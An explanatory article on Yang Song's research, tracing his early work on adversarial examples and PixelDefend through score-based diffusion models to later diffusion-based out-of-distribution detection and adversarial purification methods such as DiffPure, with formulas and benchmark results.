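# Yang Song's work on generative models, adversarial robustness and distribution shift

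## Yang Song's early work and the ideas behind it

Yang Song is a machine-learning researcher who helped develop score-based diffusion models, the kind of generative model used in many current image, video and audio generators. A generative model learns the overall patterns in a collection of data, such as photographs, and can then produce new examples. Some kinds can also estimate how probable a given example is. Before the diffusion work, Song used generative models to study why image classifiers make absurd mistakes on images that someone has deliberately altered slightly. He was first author of two papers on this, one in 2017 and one in 2018.

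Song studied mathematics and physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then did a PhD in computer science at Stanford under Stefano Ermon, who co-wrote both papers. Song's CV lists a 2017 internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, hosted by Nate Kushman, who also co-wrote both papers. It also lists a 2020 internship at Google Brain, where his four hosts all became co-authors of his best-known paper on diffusion models. He worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, where he led the strategic explorations team, and then moved to Meta. His homepage lists him as Research Principal at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where he works on explorations, pretraining and AI for science.

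Yang Song is easily confused with other researchers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists more than 20 researchers with that name. Meta also employs Dawn Song, a different person who has worked on adversarial examples too. Chow (2026), in *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, describes her as the company's AI research vice president.

Yang Song's website does not discuss the risks of AI in general. His published concern with safety is limited to attacks on systems such as self-driving cars, which the two early papers discuss.

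### Attacks on image classifiers

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research here uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "ship". Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a ResNet, a common type of neural network, that labels 92% of the test photographs correctly.

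An adversarial example is an input designed so that a classifier mislabels it but a person doesn't. For example, an attacker might add faint noise to a photograph of a dog so that the network labels it "ship". The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. With ε = 8, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change people barely notice.

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and finding the right noise for the dog photograph becomes a matter of calculus. Let L(X, y) be the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true label y of image X a low probability. The fast gradient sign method works out, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

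$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X L(X, y))$$

The basic iterative method, also called projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this in smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a given attack and budget. At ε = 8, the ResNet's accuracy falls from 92% on clean photographs to 15% under the one-step attack and 0% under the iterative one. Random noise within the same budget lowers it to 87%.

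Those numbers describe a network with no defence. For a defended network, the attack that matters is the adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. If the defender blurs every photograph before classifying it, the blur may remove the noise added to the dog photograph, so an adaptive attacker includes the blur in the gradient calculation and looks for noise that survives it.

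### Covariate shift as the explanation

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, while the correct label for each input stays the same. PixelDefend gives the example of a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then used to read house numbers in street photographs. A 7 has the same label in both settings, but training only on handwritten digits doesn't ensure that the network will recognize a 7 in a photograph.

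Song and his co-authors proposed that adversarial noise does the same thing on a tiny scale. They hypothesized that "adversarial examples largely lie in the low probability regions of the distribution" behind the training data, where the classifier has had too few examples to learn from and so makes mistakes. This would also explain transfer, in which an image built to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture. Networks that learned from the same data would share the same gaps.

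The other half of the hypothesis is that a model of the training distribution can expose the shift. Such a model assigns each image a likelihood, meaning a probability or probability density. Song (2022), in *Diffusion and Score-Based Generative Models*, a recorded tutorial, gives a homely example: a good model of dog pictures gives a chihuahua a high probability and a muffin a low one. The model in PixelDefend was PixelCNN, which goes through an image row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it. The likelihood of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

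$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Although PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the ResNet, it typically gave adversarial images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean images. A density model can therefore detect differences that people barely see but that cause the classifier to fail.

It is much less clear whether the low likelihood causes the errors. Random noise also pushes images out of the training distribution, and the ResNet copes with it fairly well. Song and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to an inductive bias, a built-in tendency in how networks generalise, that many networks share. That may be right, but it means that low likelihood alone is evidently not enough to produce a mistake. The direction of the noise matters a great deal, and covariate shift alone cannot predict which directions cause errors.

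The second paper, *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), dropped the perturbation budget and used a generative model to generate whole misleading images. Its conclusion attributes both kinds of attack to covariate shift. Standard training minimises a classifier's average error on the training data, which guarantees nothing about inputs from a different distribution. The paper therefore calls for "new training methods that can generalize to different input distributions", or methods that "reliably detect covariate shift".

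The 2018 attack searches for images that are likely under its generative model but that the classifier gets wrong, so these images need not be improbable in the way PixelDefend describes. Selecting inputs because the classifier fails on them changes the input distribution, whatever the inputs look like. This is covariate shift in a weak sense, and it is true of nearly every attack. PixelDefend makes the stronger claim that a density model assigns the inputs low probability, and a likelihood test depends on that claim.

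### From likelihoods to scores

PixelDefend was also a method for repairing images. It looked for the most probable image within a small distance of a suspicious one, and gave that image to the classifier. The obvious search method, following the gradient of the likelihood uphill, failed. Song and his co-authors ran a standard optimiser, L-BFGS-B, from 100 random starting points for each of ten attacked photographs. Most runs did not make the image any more probable than the attacked one, and many made it less probable. The team blamed PixelCNN's "rugged gradient landscape" and instead chose pixel values greedily, one at a time.

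In the related-work section of the same paper, Song and colleagues made a suggestion that now looks prescient, that several existing methods for moving data points from low-density to high-density regions might be adapted to learn a "purification network" that would do the repair directly. These methods included direct estimation of the density gradient and denoising autoencoders, which are networks that learn to remove noise.

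The gradient of the log density with respect to the input is what Song's later work calls the score:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x)$$

For a CIFAR-10 photograph this is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, which together point in the direction where the density grows fastest. Song's blog post *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* explains why it is easier to learn than the density itself. Suppose a neural network computes some number f(x) for each image. Turning that into a probability density takes a normalising constant Z, so that the total comes to one:

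$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-f(x)}}{Z}$$

Z is an integral over all possible images, and for a general network nobody can compute it. PixelCNN gets around the problem by restricting its architecture. The score removes it, because log Z does not depend on x and its gradient is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -\nabla_x f(x)$$

Any network that takes an image and returns a list of the same length can therefore serve as a score model.

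Nobody knows the true score of the distribution of photographs, but a family of methods called score matching can train the network without it. One variant, denoising score matching, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x to get a noisy image x̃, then trains the network to output (x − x̃)/σ², which points from the noisy image back towards the clean one. The output that is best on average over many images is exactly the score of the noisy data. A network that has learned this is in effect a denoiser, which is why the denoising autoencoders in PixelDefend's list belong to the same family.

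One difficulty remained. A score model learns well only where there are data, and its estimates are poor in low-density regions. If PixelDefend's hypothesis holds, those are the regions where adversarial images sit, so a naive score model would be least reliable exactly where a defender needed it. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (the blog post later reused the title), dealt with the problem by adding noise. Heavy noise spreads the data into the empty regions but ruins the detail, and light noise keeps the detail but leaves the gaps. So they trained one network on many noise levels at once, with the level as an extra input. To generate an image they started from random values and repeated the step

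$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, s(x, \sigma) + \sqrt{2\eta}\, z$$

where s is the score model, η a small step size and z fresh Gaussian noise. They ran this first at the highest noise level and then at each lower one in turn.

Song's 2021 paper with Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and others, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the ladder of noise levels with a continuous process. Song writes the forward process, which turns data into noise, as

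$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to T (almost pure noise), and dw is an infinitesimal amount of random noise. The function f, which is not the network above, sets any systematic drift, and g sets the strength of the noise. The designer picks both by hand. A process of this form has a reverse, which runs from T back to 0:

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w}$$

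where p_t is the density of the data after noising up to time t, and dw̄ is the same kind of noise for time running backwards. The one unknown is the score. Put a trained score model in its place and the equation turns noise into images. The run does not have to begin from pure noise, either. DiffPure, a later defence by other researchers, begins it from an adversarial image with some noise added.

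The same model also yields likelihoods. There is a companion equation with no randomness in it that passes through the same densities p_t at every moment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t) = f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

It carries each image along a fixed path to one point in the noise distribution, where the density is known. Adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the path gives the density at the start:

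$$\log p_0(x(0)) = \log p_T(x(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v(x(t),t)\,dt$$

The likelihoods are good. They are usually measured in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so lower is better. Song reports 2.99 on CIFAR-10, against 3.29 for the best earlier model in the comparison. Training for likelihood lowered this to 2.83, close to the 2.80 of Sparse Transformer, which, like PixelCNN, predicts an image one value at a time. In the tutorial, Song lists outlier detection as one use for likelihoods. A single diffusion model therefore provides both a likelihood for testing an image and a usable direction in which to move it, the two things PixelDefend needed from PixelCNN.

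### One research program or two?

By his own account, Song's work on score-based models began in 2019, when he tried to make score matching work at scale for energy-based models, which define a density through an unnormalised f(x) as above. His first method trained well, but to his surprise the models could not generate reasonable samples even of MNIST digits. Working out why led him to the multiple noise levels. He adds that he did not know at the time about the diffusion model that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had proposed in 2015, which Quanta Magazine (2023) describes as lying dormant until two graduate students made it work. Score-based models do overlap with PixelDefend's "purification network", but Song's account does not mention adversarial examples or give any reason to treat PixelDefend as the origin.

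"Research program" is partly a label that later readers have applied. Song was first author of only two papers on robustness, and other people did most of the later defensive work with diffusion models. But he kept some involvement in the subject. His publications page lists him as a co-author of a 2019 defence with proven bounds against unrestricted attacks, a 2019 report on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and a 2020 method that halved the number of queries that leading attacks needed against classifiers whose weights the attacker cannot see.

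*Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, a 2021 paper by Roland Zimmermann, Song and others, combines his interests in generative models and adversarial robustness. They used score-based models as classifiers on CIFAR-10, hoping that a model of the whole data distribution would be harder to fool. The models reached the best accuracy of any generative classifier on that dataset. However, they were at most slightly more robust than ordinary classifiers to common image corruptions, and adversarial perturbations still fooled them.

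## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. PixelDefend's detector computes each image's likelihood under PixelCNN and converts it to a p-value with a rank test.

### The rank test

Song and colleagues first train a PixelCNN on clean images only. They compute the likelihood of the new image X′ and of each of the N training images, and let T be the number of training images that are no more likely than the new one. The p-value is

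$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more likely than the new image, then p = 500/50,001, or about 0.01. If the new image came from the training distribution, every rank would be equally probable, so a rank this low or lower would occur about once in a hundred images.

The PixelCNN was trained on the 50,000 training images, so it might assign them higher probabilities than new images from the same distribution. However, the p-values of clean test photographs were almost uniform, so this bias seems slight. The test works on a single suspicious image, whereas an earlier statistical test by Grosse and others needed a large batch.

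Song and colleagues tried five kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8: random noise, the one-step gradient attack, the basic iterative method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All five lowered the likelihood, and the first three were the easiest to detect. DeepFool looks for the nearest point across the classifier's decision boundary, and Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that works, so it makes sense that their images stayed closer to clean ones.

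The four real attacks targeted the ResNet, though, and none tried to keep the likelihood high. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the detector would handle an adaptive attack, one designed to evade it too. Song and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed several earlier detectors, which is not an encouraging precedent.

### Unlikely images that the classifier gets right

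Random noise makes images unlikely under PixelCNN but has little effect on the ResNet's accuracy. PixelCNN assigned more than 4.5 bits per dimension to 9,874 of the 10,000 test images with random noise, compared with 175 of the clean images. A detector that rejects images above this threshold would therefore reject nearly all the noisy images, even though the ResNet labels 87% of them correctly.

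Song and colleagues answer with a constructed example. Their second classifier copies the ResNet on any image below 4.5 bits and guesses at random above that. It would get about 90.6% of clean images right but only 11.0% of the noisy ones. This shows that good accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee good accuracy on noisy ones. But the example is contrived, and it proves only that a classifier *can* fail on unlikely images. The detector rests on a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that no prediction outside the training distribution is reliable. This is a reasonable policy where false alarms do little harm.

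The paper's conclusion describes another limitation, that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning it detects perturbations that lower the likelihood much more easily than ones that raise it. The rank test has the same limitation, since an unfamiliar image with a very high likelihood gets a p-value near 1 and passes.

### The likelihood paradox

Generative models can assign high likelihoods to many images from outside their training distribution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a flow-based model, which maps images to a simple distribution through an invertible function and can compute exact likelihoods. It needed 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that it was not trained on. Fewer bits mean a higher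 likelihood, so Glow assigned higher likelihoods on average to the SVHN images, by about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image.

The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted upwards, so a few outliers did not explain the result. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders showed the same effect. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) likewise assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to Fashion-MNIST images. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

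In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to the complexity of the input. A smooth image is easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever it shows. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a supporting experiment that repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels in random noise to show that simpler inputs can get higher likelihoods. Input complexity would also explain PixelDefend's success, since adversarial noise adds fine detail that is hard to predict. If so, the rank test mostly detects roughness, and an attack that made images smoother might evade it.

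Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, which is that samples from a distribution need not lie where its density is highest. The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, for example, peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples fall in a thin shell about 55 standard deviations away (the square root of 3,072), called the typical set. On this view, a test should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick and colleagues built such a test, and it caught the unfamiliar data in several of the hard cases. It cannot detect unfamiliar images that have ordinary likelihoods.

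Another explanation, which *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) credits to Kamkari and others, is geometric. Density is probability per unit of volume. If house numbers lie close to a thin, low-dimensional sheet in the space of images, a model can give that sheet a very high density and still almost never generate a house number, because the sheet has almost no volume. These explanations overlap a good deal, because a simple image has few ways to vary, which is roughly what low-dimensional means.

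### Likelihood ratios

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image from outside the training distribution gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen image from inside it. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give higher anomaly scores to images from inside the distribution.

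Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repaired the likelihood by dividing out the part that comes from the background. They trained a second model, p_b, on perturbed copies of the training images, so that it learned general image statistics but less about the objects, and scored each image by

$$\log p(x) - \log p_b(x)$$

With Fashion-MNIST as the training data and MNIST as the unfamiliar data, AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996.

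Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with an ordinary compression program. Their score is the generative model's bits per dimension minus the compressor's. Suppose the compressor uses 5 bits per dimension for a dog photograph and 3 for a house number (invented figures). With Glow's averages, the dog scores 3.46 − 5 = −1.54 and the house number scores 2.39 − 3 = −0.61. The house number now has the higher score, which correctly marks it as more suspicious.

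Theory supports using ratios. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible detector ranks inputs by p_out(x)/p_in(x), the density of the unfamiliar data divided by that of the training data. But p_out is unknown, and *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets the background model and the compressor as two stand-ins for it.

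Correcting the likelihood can make detection worse. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background term helps on average only if the background model gives unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data, which is not guaranteed. In results compiled by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) in *SCOPED*, with CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as unfamiliar data, the compression correction raises the AUROC of a diffusion model's likelihood from 0.091 to 0.921. With the datasets swapped, it lowers the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.080. The correction mostly favours the more complex dataset, whether or not the model was trained on it.

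### Detectors built on diffusion models

So the paradox also affects diffusion models, however well their likelihoods measure fit. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that complexity strongly affects the likelihood terms from low noise levels, and proposed their own corrected ratio. Most other detectors of this kind replace the likelihood with something else that the model computes.

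**Score norms.** Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) measure the length of the score, the gradient that a diffusion model learns, at several noise levels and flag images whose set of lengths is unusual for the training data. In Barkley and colleagues' table, this method gets 0.957 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.615 against CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 other classes. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, show why a simple threshold on the length would fail. SVHN images have shorter scores than CIFAR-10 images, and the lengths for CIFAR-100 overlap heavily with those for CIFAR-10. Learning the usual lengths makes it possible to flag scores that are unusually short, but doesn't help where the lengths overlap.

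Some detectors have a model reconstruct an altered image, then compare the result with the original. DDPM-OOD (Graham and others, 2023) adds noise for the model to remove, while Liu and others (2023) mask part of the image for the model to fill in. Both methods assume that a model trained on, say, dogs and ships will restore images of anything else poorly.

Javid and colleagues explain when this hope fails. Let a noised image be α_t x + β_t ε, where ε is Gaussian noise, and let p_t and q_t be the densities of noised familiar and unfamiliar images. For an ideal denoiser, the average squared error on unfamiliar images minus that on familiar ones is

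$$\Delta(t) = B(t) + \frac{\beta_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\left[\lVert\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\rVert^2\right]$$

The second term is the penalty for using the wrong model, and it is never negative. B(t) compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with the best denoiser for its own kind. The house numbers in SVHN are easier to denoise than CIFAR images, so B(t) is negative. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as training data, the penalty offset only 18–51% of B(t), and the models restored SVHN more accurately than the images they had trained on. The complexity problem therefore affects denoising error too. DDPM-OOD does better than raw pixel error here, perhaps because it adds a perceptual measure of similarity.

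DiffPath, by Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), measures how fast the deterministic path from an image to noise changes and how much it bends. One model can be used for many datasets, including ones it wasn't trained on. The steps must run in sequence, but ten are enough.

**Curvature.** SCOPED, the method of Barkley and colleagues, goes back to the typical set. Let s(x) be the score and κ(x) the curvature, here minus the sum of the second derivatives of the log density. For samples from a distribution, the average of ‖s‖² equals the average of κ, so the ratio

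$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert s(x)\rVert^2}{\kappa(x)}$$

should be close to 1 for typical samples. In the Gaussian example it is 0 at the centre, 1 on the shell and 4 at twice that distance. Unlike the likelihood, it marks the centre as odd. Real values vary between datasets and models, so Barkley and colleagues learn the usual range from familiar images. The default version checks two noise levels, at a cost of roughly four runs of the network per image.

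**Covariance.** EigenScore measures how widely the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image vary. Shoushtari and colleagues change the noisy image slightly, see how far the denoised output moves, and use this to estimate the few directions of greatest uncertainty. They argue that uncertainty must on average be greater for unfamiliar images. But their argument shows only that the wrong denoiser does worse than the right one on the *same* unfamiliar images. It doesn't establish that uncertainty is greater for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, because the familiar ones may be harder to denoise. The equation from DUO, which shares an author with EigenScore, supplies the term missing from this comparison.

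### Results in late 2026

DUO, from November 2026, combines two of these signals, reconstruction error and the sensitivity of a layer inside the denoiser. Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity by nudging the noisy image in 32 random directions and finding the layer's three strongest directions of response. They illustrate the benefit of combining the signals with training data on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data halfway between them. Under heavy noise, an image could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser predicts the middle. It therefore restores the unfamiliar points well, but the layer's sensitivity still reflects the ambiguity between the sheets.

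The table gives some of their AUROC results. "Likelihood" is the plain likelihood of a diffusion model, and the average covers all twelve pairs in the benchmark.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
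| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| SVHN | CelebA (faces) | 0.636 | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best average and is faster than the alternatives, taking 0.28 seconds per image compared with 9.48 for EigenScore and 191 for Liu's inpainting method. But it is close to guessing when the model was trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images are faces, a distinction a person would find trivial. Each test used only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images, so the gap between 0.880 and 0.876 is too small to be meaningful.

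Scores are much less reliable to compare between papers than within one table. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Barkley and colleagues report 0.390 for DDPM-OOD and 0.091 for plain diffusion likelihood, while DUO's table lists 0.944 and 0.545. EigenScore averages 0.869 in its own paper but 0.838 elsewhere, and most of the difference comes from one pair, CIFAR-100 and faces. Training, preprocessing and settings evidently matter about as much as the choice of method. These image benchmarks also test only whether a detector can tell one whole dataset from another. They contain no adversarial images, so they don't show whether the newer detectors would catch them, which was PixelDefend's original purpose.

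### Likelihoods of features

Järve and colleagues suspect that the problem is the use of pixel coordinates, not likelihood itself. Density depends on the coordinates. For example, stretching one region of a line tenfold reduces its density to a tenth, although the region contains the same points. A likelihood test is optimal if the unfamiliar data are spread evenly, which also depends on the coordinates.

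So they ran photographs through a ResNet-18 classifier, took the activations of its second-to-last layer, and trained a diffusion model on those. They computed likelihoods with the flow equation that Song and his co-authors used in 2021. With CIFAR-10 as training data, AUROC was 0.933 against SVHN and 0.865 against CIFAR-100, so the paradox no longer appeared for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A leading simple method, which measures distance to the nearest training examples in the same feature space, scored 0.927 and 0.897.

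The likelihood worked poorly on ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of larger photographs. It scored 0.522 against similar datasets, which is close to guessing, and 0.638 against more distant ones. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained. This is plausible, because a single Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.709 and 0.772.

### Choosing a detector

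No score is best in every case, so the choice depends on what kind of unfamiliar data the user expects. Javid and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, another set of everyday photographs, and DiffPath reached 0.993 to DUO's 0.952. DiffPath is nearly useless against CIFAR-100, however. When they used a few examples of unfamiliar data to choose DUO's layer and noise levels, its average rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

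Classifier features suit a user who has labels and is concerned about unfamiliar subjects, but they are riskier against an attacker. Song and colleagues warned that an attacker who can exploit a classifier's weaknesses may be able to use them to evade a detector that relies on the same classifier, so they built a separate model of the pixels.

The threshold needs separate thought because AUROC averages over all thresholds. In Järve and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a detector with a fairly high AUROC of 0.865 still got 63% of one group wrong at the threshold where it got 95% of the other right. A p-value like PixelDefend's fixes the false alarm rate in advance, but when unfamiliar images are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. For example, if 100 of 100,000 images are unfamiliar, a detector that flags every image with p below 0.01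 will raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 unfamiliar images.

Detection probably depends most on how close the unfamiliar data are to the training data. Järve and colleagues cite a proof by Fang and others that no method can learn from familiar data alone to detect every kind of unfamiliar data. Results also depend on which dataset is used for training. DUO scores 0.876 at detecting CIFAR-100 images after training on CIFAR-10, but 0.657 when the datasets are swapped, possibly because ten new classes differ less from a training set that already covers 100 varied classes.

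## Removing adversarial perturbations with generative models

Many applications still need a label for a suspicious image, so rejecting it is not enough. Adversarial purification uses a generative model to remove the perturbation before the image is classified. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect. But purification is unusually hard to test, and most early results overstated how robust it was.

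### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues look for the most probable image X* that is close to the input X:

$$\max_{X^*}\; p(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X^* - X\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

The constraint limits the change in each colour value to ε_defend. Nobody can solve this optimization problem exactly for PixelCNN, and following the gradient failed, so PixelDefend chooses one colour value at a time, row by row.

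For CIFAR-10, the team set ε_defend to 16, deliberately more than the attacker's likely budget. A colour value of 120 can therefore become anything from 104 to 136. PixelCNN gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values, based on the values already cleaned, and PixelDefend chooses the most probable one within the range. If 90 is the most probable value overall but 107 is the most probable within the range, PixelDefend chooses 107. The image goes to the classifier after all 3,072 of its values have been processed this way. A graphics card of the time could clean 3.6 images per second.

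If ε_defend is too small, some of the perturbation remains, but if it is too large, every image moves towards the same highly probable picture. Song and colleagues therefore added a variant that leaves an image unchanged when its likelihood is already high. They chose the cut-off using knowledge of the possible attacks, and they concede that this variant is therefore no longer independent of the attack.

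At ε = 8, PixelDefend raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean photographs from 92% to 85%. The best result under attack, 70%, came from applying the variant to a network that had been adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels). The best defence without PixelDefend reached 32%.

That comparison unfairly favors PixelDefend, because the 32% is for an adversarially trained network under attacks designed against that network, whereas the attacks on PixelDefend were designed against the classifier alone and did not account for the cleaning step.

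### Why the first attacks failed

Song and colleagues knew that the real test of PixelDefend was an adaptive attack, and gave three reasons for thinking one would be hard to build. First, as a single network, PixelDefend is so deep that the gradient vanishes before it reaches the input. Second, PixelCNN's likelihood is difficult to optimise with gradient methods, as their own failed attempts had shown. Third, the generative model and the classifier are trained separately, so changes that make an image more probable should have little to do with changes that cause a mistake. When they tried attacking the whole system, the attack took about ten hours for 100 images and returned the originals unchanged. They promised to release their code and invited others to build a better attack.

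Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a more effective attack that cut the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9% with practically the same perturbation budget. They used their own classifier and a newer version of PixelCNN than the experiment that gave 46%, but these differences are unlikely to explain much of the gap. In the same study, a network adversarially trained by the method of Madry and others, which uses PGD to make the training examples, kept 47% accuracy. Adding PixelDefend to that network did not make it more robust.

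A defence has obfuscated gradients if it makes the attacker's gradient useless without removing the model's errors. The defence may contain steps with no usable derivative, behave randomly, or involve a very deep computation. A standard attack then fails, so the measured accuracy looks high, but the adversarial images still exist and an attacker with a better estimate of the gradient can find them. A crude estimate was enough against PixelDefend, because its purifier returns nearly the same image it receives and so has little effect on which changes are harmful.

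Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the same conference and found obfuscated gradients in seven, including PixelDefend. They also argue that a defence is no more robust than another merely because it takes ten times longer to break. The ten hours needed to attack 100 images were therefore not evidence that PixelDefend was robust.

### DiffPure

Diffusion models revived purification. In 2021, Yoon, Hwang and Lee used one of Song and Ermon's score models to purify attacked images, moving each image towards higher density in small noisy steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which adds noise to the image by running the forward process up to a time t*, then runs the reverse process back to 0 and classifies the result. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used a diffusion model that Song had released.

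The noising takes one line. If x_a is the attacked image and ε is standard Gaussian noise (here not the budget), then

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds\right)$$

The function β sets how fast noise is added. In Song's standard schedule, as given in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20 as t goes from 0 to 1, and colour values run from −1 to 1. With t* = 0.1, the setting used for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, the integral is 0.1095 and α is 0.896. DiffPure therefore multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. On this scale the attacker can change each value by at most 16/255, or 0.063, so the added noise is typically about five times as large as the perturbation.

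Nie and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{KL}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[\lVert\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\rVert^2\right]$$

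where g(t) is the strength of the noise. The right-hand side is never positive, so noising always brings the two distributions closer together, and it does so faster where their scores disagree more.

This holds for any attack, but it doesn't show how close the distributions are by time t*. A rough calculation suggests that they can still be far apart. If the attacker uses the full budget on all 3,072 values, the perturbation has a length of about 3.5 (0.063 times the square root of 3,072), or 3.3 after the scaling. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in any one direction, including the direction of the perturbation. Someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could therefore easily tell from the noisy version whether the perturbation was there, even though the noise is typically much larger than the perturbation at each pixel.

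Adding more noise removes more of the attack, but also more of the image's content. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, which sets the amount of noise. The bound is lowest at t* = 0, where DiffPure leaves the image unchanged, so it reflects the harm from adding noise but not the benefit. The evidence for an intermediate t* comes from experiments, in which accuracy on clean photographs fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

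Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 512 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it scored 70.6% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network that used no extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it scored 40.9% with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.9%.

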